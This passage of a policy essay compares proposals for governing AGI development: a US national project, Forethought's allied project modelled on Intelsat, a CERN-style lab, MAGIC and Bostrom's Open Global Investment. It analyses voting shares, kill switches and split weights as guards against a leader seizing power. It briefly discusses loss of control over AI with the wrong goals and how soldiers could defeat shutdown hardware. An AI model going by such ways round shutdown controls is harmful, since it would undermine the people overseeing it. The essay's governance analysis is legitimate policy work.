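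The main arguments for a single project are that it would reduce racing between companies and better protect model weights from theft. It would also reduce the chances of someone building an uncontrollable system by mistake. Hadshar and Davidson accept much of this but doubt that the benefits would be large. They argue that regulation could slow a race between companies, and that a national project might provoke China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal the weights. They conclude that centralization is probably harmful on balance, but stress that they are very uncertain.

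Much of the disagreement is about which disaster seems more likely. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, and say that a higher figure might change their conclusion. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider loss of control the default outcome if developers soon build AI far beyond human ability. Even so, they would prefer an international halt to a national project. They rate a national project's risk of loss of control as high, the same as for lightly regulated companies. They expect it to reduce misuse by terrorists and other outsiders, but to bring a greater risk of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. Their open research questions include how a national project could be publicly accountable, "if this is a goal".

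The evidence favors having several projects rather than one to protect against capture, provided that regulators can keep competition between them from becoming reckless. The companies could still all give in to the same president, but the president would have to pressure each of them.

Hadshar and Davidson also describe two arrangements between these extremes. In the first, a central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would leave the most powerful weights with the government. In the second, several companies would train their own models and keep the weights, but would need a central body's approval for any model much more capable than earlier ones. A president who took control of that body could approve a dangerous training run but would still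 need a company willing to carry it out.

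## Proposed charters for an allied or international AGI project

In an American project, a determined president could dismiss or replace most of the people meant to check it. Foreign governments would be harder to remove because the president has no power to dismiss them. Several researchers have therefore proposed that countries build AGI together, under a treaty that gives each country a vote, some of the hardware, or a way to shut the project down.

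### Why partners might demand checks

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to be harder to capture than a single democracy. Each government would fear losing power to the others, so it would insist on checks before joining. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so requiring several of them to agree is also safer than relying on one.

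Whether sharing control among several leaders makes a power grab less likely depends on how the votes are divided. Suppose each of nine leaders has a 10 percent chance of wanting to use the project to seize power. If they have equal votes and their intentions are independent, the chance that at least five of them want this is about one in 1,100. If one leader has most of the votes and a simple majority decides, the chance is one in ten. Independence is also doubtful, because allied countries can turn toward authoritarian leaders at the same time. Forethought cites a survey in which 31 percent of people in the countries most likely to join thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 64 percent for all 24 countries surveyed.

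Fear of the United States would give partners a reason to demand checks, but they would also need bargaining power. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. These threats have some force because, as Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers in the world. But the threats would be much weaker once the United States had enough chips to build AGI, so partners would have to secure checks before then.

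Partners would also bargain mainly for their own protection. A foreign government might not care whether a president used AI against American opponents, as long as it kept its chips and its share of the profits. The most useful checks for Americans are those that also protect foreigners, such as a ban on training models to obey one person.

### Forethought's design

Forethought's proposed project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip industry. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares.

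Member countries would finance the project and agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved. In return, they would receive votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy the best chips. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

Countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access to its AI, a small share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, if they trained no forbidden models and did not attack members. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that broke these conditions.

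The United States would own 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would own 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, leaving 23 percent for sale to new members. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies' shares would carry no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could provide on its own.

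Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on what it is trained to value. Forethought suggests that one such limit should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

The list of major decisions does not include starting a training run or giving one official private access to a model without safeguards. The United States might be able to approve both on its own, unless the members agreed that private access counted as deployment. The project would still have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

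Half of the data centers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The United States might reject this arrangement because six allies could unlock the weights without its consent.

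Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. It tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries that such a project might make decisions slowly and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

### Counting a contested vote

Suppose a president wants to repeal the rule against models loyal to one person, and the other eight founders object. Under the full voting rule, the proposal fails because it needs the support of six founders. Any four founders can block it, however few shares they own.

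The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the result depends on who owns the 23 percent that was for sale.

| Owners of the 23 percent | Votes that count | US share of the votes | Can the United States repeal the rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries own all of it | 100 | 52 percent | No, it needs almost 15 more votes |
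| Companies own all of it | 77 | 67.5 percent | Yes |
| Nobody has bought any yet | 77, if unsold shares carry no votes | 67.5 percent | Yes |

If countries owned all the shares for sale, the president would need votes from newer members to reach two-thirds, since the other founders had refused. If companies owned those shares, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the vote on its own. Its share would be even larger if the 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing carried no votes, which the draft leaves unclear.

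The omission is probably a mistake, because Forethought wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions. Adding the founders' test to the treaty would correct it, as would requiring two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares. The draft also omits the kill switches and the split weights, so the allies would need to have those added to the treaty.

### Intelsat, the model for the plan

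Intelsat was the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but chose to share it because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

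In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global communications satellite network with other nations. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement two years later. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives Comsat 61 percent of the votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Countries that joined later could receive no more than 17 percent in total, and the original members' shares would shrink proportionally, so Comsat's share could fall only to just over half.

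Comsat still needed other members' support for fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite. Those supporting members had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points beyond Comsat's share. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 for some of these decisions. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch or a contract, but could not stop it if the other three sided with Comsat. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

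Comsat, the member with the most votes, also managed the network's daily operations. But it had to give the other members' representatives whatever information they needed to do their jobs. Forethought's draft treaty contains no such duty, although an AGI project would be much harder to follow from outside than a satellite program.

The Europeans accepted the interim terms partly because they came with a promise to negotiate new ones. Both sides expected America's technical lead to shrink. Talks began in 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. Comsat lost management of the network after a transition period.

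Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no member of the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. An important decision needed the support of either four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the members, however few votes they held. The United States alone could block a two-thirds vote, but needed three other members to be sure of stopping a proposal. The board appointed a director general, subject to approval by an assembly in which each country had one vote, and could dismiss them only for cause.

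The United States also had power that did not depend on votes. European countries wanted regional satellites of their own but needed American rockets to launch them. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, sent to Comsat's president in 1971, explains that the government would use this advantage by promising in advance to launch only those satellites that two-thirds of Intelsat's member countries had approved. Johnson saw almost no chance of a proposal getting that many votes if the United States opposed it as harmful to Intelsat.

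The United States later turned against Intelsat's monopoly. President Reagan decided in 1984 that competing satellite systems were in the national interest, according to *Telecommunications*, Hecker's (2005) testimony for the Government Accountability Office. New companies complained about Intelsat's legal privileges, and some of its members found decisions among so many governments too slow. In 2000 Congress made privatization a condition of Intelsat's American licenses, and in July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company in Bermuda.

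### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Intelsat shows that a dominant country may share control of an important technology and later accept a smaller vote. But the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, while AGI that speeds up AI research might increase the leader's advantage. Forethought accepts that this could make the United States less willing to give up influence later. Its draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but five years after AGI the strongest member might no longer need the other members' cooperation.

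Intelsat's communications satellites could not replace the people a coup requires, and military forces kept their most sensitive communications on separate systems. An AGI project's models could be useful to an army or a secret police force from the start. A member's withdrawal would also be more dangerous. A member could leave Intelsat with three months' notice, but if the United States left an AGI project, half of the project's data centers would still be on its territory.

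The United States now depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, which would give allies leverage they lacked in 1964. Forethought's plan uses only part of this leverage because Taiwan would not be a founder. Taiwan's government could still threaten to restrict chip exports, but it would have no place in the founders' test.

### A CERN-style laboratory and MAGIC

Other proposals would have governments run the research themselves. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model. Its member states contribute according to their national income, but each has one vote on its council. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an AGI version that could include only Western allies or most of the world.

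*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI development. Member countries would ban large training runs everywhere else.

| | Forethought's project | CERN-style laboratory | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders, then others | Western allies or a wider group | Open to all countries |
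| Votes | By equity, with 52 percent for the United States | One per country, if it copied CERN | Not among its defining features |
| Weights and data centers | Spread among the founders | At the shared laboratory | At one secure site in a neutral country |
| What members receive | Profits, votes and chips | Shared research and access | An equitable share of the benefits |
| Main limit on the leading country | Two-thirds votes, kill switches and split weights | Equal votes | Neutral location and a ban on rival projects |

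One vote per country would restrain the United States far more than Forethought's plan, so the United States would be less likely to join. Bostrom worries that an AGI laboratory would have to prevent its multinational staff from taking its models home, whereas physicists at CERN have little reason to hide their results. The laboratory would also need a great deal of public money, and private companies could still compete unless governments banned their work.

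MAGIC would ban companies from training models above a computing limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10²⁴ calculations per training run. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already used about twenty times as many. The ban would therefore have stopped companies from training new models as large as one the public was already using. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether countries would agree to a ban and what rules they would need to enforce it.

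MAGIC's laboratory would have no internet connection and might be in a country such as Singapore. That location would keep its computers out of reach of American and Chinese police, but not of Singapore's. *Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a way to give the world democratic oversight of advanced AI. But scientists could go to prison for revealing its secrets, and like any single project, it would have no rival able to test its work. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single site might slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A network would also be harder to seize.

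Countries could instead jointly enforce limits on AI research without developing AGI together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a council, initially made up of the United States and China, to oversee these limits. There would be no shared AGI to capture, but each government would have to trust inspections to find the other's secret work.

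### Open Global Investment

Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to one or more private companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom describes this as close to the existing situation and offers it without great conviction.

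The main protection against capture would be a double veto. The government could forbid a product that the company wanted to release, and the company could refuse to build something the government wanted. In a nationalized project, only the government would have to agree. Company law and property rights are also better tested than any new treaty, and wealthy shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to resist a takeover.

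Bostrom also considers this arrangement fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population from ownership. Shares under this arrangement would go mostly to the rich, but ownership of an American project would be still more unequal worldwide, even if every American had an equal stake.

The company's veto might be weak in practice, because a president can use the Defense Production Act to make it fill government orders first. The United States can also restrict foreign shareholders' votes and access to information when a company does sensitive military work. Foreign owners could therefore lose their influence just as the company's AI became useful for seizing power.

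The company's veto could also belong to one person. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share might have 1,000. If 1 percent of shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders' shares would carry about 91 percent of the votes. These numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely distributed. But if a single founder held all the founders' shares, a president would need to persuade or threaten only that founder to overcome the double veto. Competing companies would make this harder, and Bostrom's model allows for either one company or several.

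### Seizure, delay and world government

The host country can send police or soldiers into data centers on its territory, whatever a treaty or company charter promises. To address this, Bostrom proposes keeping some data centers and copies of the weights abroad and giving other countries a shared kill switch. Each country would regularly send a signed message, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries took part and the machines needed four messages, any six could stop the project by withholding their messages, but one hostile or careless ally could not. The United States could not keep the project running alone.

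This is better than giving every leader a separate switch, but soldiers inside the building could try to replace the equipment that checks the messages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on hardware controls that are not yet reliable enough. Keeping assets abroad would also protect a company's factories better than its models, because a government that seized one usable copy of the weights would not need the other copies. These measures could make a seizure harder to carry out and easier to notice, but allies should not count on them to prevent it.

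Sharing control would also slow decisions. Forethought accepts that an international project might be more bureaucratic and could fall behind its competitors. It replies that the United States could make most decisions alone, and that larger training runs should give the project enough of a lead to take its time. But letting the United States make most decisions alone would remove much of the protection that partners were supposed to provide. A better compromise would let one member order an urgent defensive measure for a few days, but require the full vote before anyone deployed a new model or changed its loyalties. Intelsat's 60-day rule would be a poor precedent for those decisions, because it made approval easier after a delay.

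The most serious worry is that an allied project, even one that protected its members from one another, could become a de facto world government, able to disarm every other country. A coalition could be even harder to resist than a single country, as Forethought concedes, because it would have more military power, could control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries outside.

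Forethought replies that a project run by several democracies would still be safer than one run by a single country or company. Fixed voting shares would stop a member from gaining power by rapidly increasing its population, which could include digital people. A share of the profits and promises to respect their sovereignty would give outsiders less reason to attack. The members would also agree to replace the arrangement after a set time, when AI might be able to help them design a better one.

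The reply is persuasive as an argument against control by one country, but outsiders could not enforce the promises once the project was stronger than they were. The time limit is also weak because Forethought's draft does not specify what would happen if negotiations failed. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so Comsat kept its majority during the three-year delay. If the project's authority to train and deploy models ended on the deadline, the country with the most votes would have a reason to finish the talks. But this would work only if the other members could still shut the project down.
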